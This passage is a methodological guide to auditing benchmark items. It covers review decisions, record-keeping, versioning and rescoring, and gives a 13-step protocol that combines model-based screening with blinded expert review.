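Each review should end in one of four decisions, and each has a different effect on scores.

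| Decision | When to use it | What happens to scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The item is sound, or the breach is harmless | Nothing changes |
| Revise | A repair would leave the item testing the same thing | Regrade or rerun that item |
| Remove | No reasonable repair exists | Drop the item and keep a copy in the archive |
| Uncertain | Experts disagree or lack the evidence | Report scores with and without the item |

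The record of a decision should include the item's version, the criterion and model that produced the flag, each reviewer's verdict before and after seeing the reason for the flag, the sources they used, the time taken and the exact change. Keeping individual verdicts takes almost no extra work and lets researchers answer questions that nobody thought of at the start. Fox and colleagues stored each model's verdict before any tiebreak, so they could later work out that one model alone would have flagged 28% of a sample of notes and the other 55%. Records of only the final decisions would not have shown this difference.

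A revised item should be checked as if it were new, by someone other than the person who revised it. It should also go back through the scripts and the screen, as in HEART-Bench. If the grader changed, the team also needs to retest it.

Any change that could alter a score needs a new version number, and the old version should stay available so that others can reproduce earlier results. Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, so a model that got 70% on version 1 may be as good as a newer one that got 74% on version 2. To compare them, both models should be scored on the same version.

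Rescoring often takes little work. If the team has corrected a key or a grader, it can regrade the models' stored answers. If it has reworded the question, the models have to answer again, because the clearer wording might change their responses. *BioEVAL*'s organisers avoided new runs by withholding the 19 questions that needed revision and the 2 they removed, then recalculating every model's accuracy on the other 359.

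### A protocol for the whole check

The following steps combine these choices for the 10,000-item benchmark. With the error rates assumed above, the reading takes just under 400 hours, about a quarter of the time needed to read every item once. This estimate excludes time for repairs and meetings.

1. **Write the standard.** List the criteria and their exceptions, and state what makes a breach serious enough to change an item. Try the list on 50 items and reword any criterion that people interpret differently.
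2. **Freeze the starting version.** Save the questions, keys, graders and any existing model answers. Choose the rule for combining screens and the limit on expert hours now, before seeing results.
3. **Run the scripts.** Find duplicates, missing files and format errors. Test the grader on correct answers in several formats and on answers with one deliberate mistake.
4. **Run the screens.** Have two models from different companies check every item against the criteria, and compare strong models' answers with the key. Require each flag to name the criterion, the exact location and the severity. Save the prompts and model versions.
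5. **Build the queue.** Take the 1,420 flagged items, 300 random unflagged ones, 40 items already known to be sound and 40 with planted faults. Give half of the sound items false flags. Shuffle everything and hide which group each item belongs to.
6. **Prepare the reviewers.** Match them to narrow subjects and include some people who had no part in building the benchmark or the screen. Have them judge the same 20 practice items separately, then discuss the differences. Tell them that some flags are false.
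7. **Start with a trial batch.** Review 100 flags in random order and another 100 on which the screens disagree. Calculate precision for each criterion, the share of false flags accepted and the minutes per item. Drop or reword criteria that are nearly always wrong, then rank the remaining flags by expected faults per hour, weighted by seriousness. Keep a tenth in random order.
8. **Get a first verdict.** For a disputed key, the reviewer answers the question before seeing either the key or the flag. For a fault that anyone can confirm at a glance, show the reason straight away. Don't ask for a repair yet.
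9. **Reveal the flag.** The reviewer responds to the specific objection and records a second verdict, even if it is the same as the first.
10. **Add reviewers where mistakes are costly.** A second expert independently reads every item that the first would change, and every serious flag that the first dismissed. A third settles disagreements. If that fails, mark the item uncertain and note what evidence is missing.
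11. **Repair and recheck.** Send the objection to the item's author where possible. Put each revised item through steps 3 and 4 again, and have someone who didn't write the repair approve it.
12. **Estimate what remains.** Use the 300 unflagged items to estimate the number of misses, and the planted faults to see which types the reviewers overlook. If the estimate is too high for the benchmark's purpose, improve the screen or read more unflagged items in the worst subjects.
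13. **Release and rescore.** Publish a new version number, the criteria, the counts for each decision, the reviewers' agreement and a log of changes. Regrade stored answers where only the key or grader changed, and rerun the models where the question did. Report each model's score on the old version, the new version and the removed items, and give users a way to report faults for the next round.
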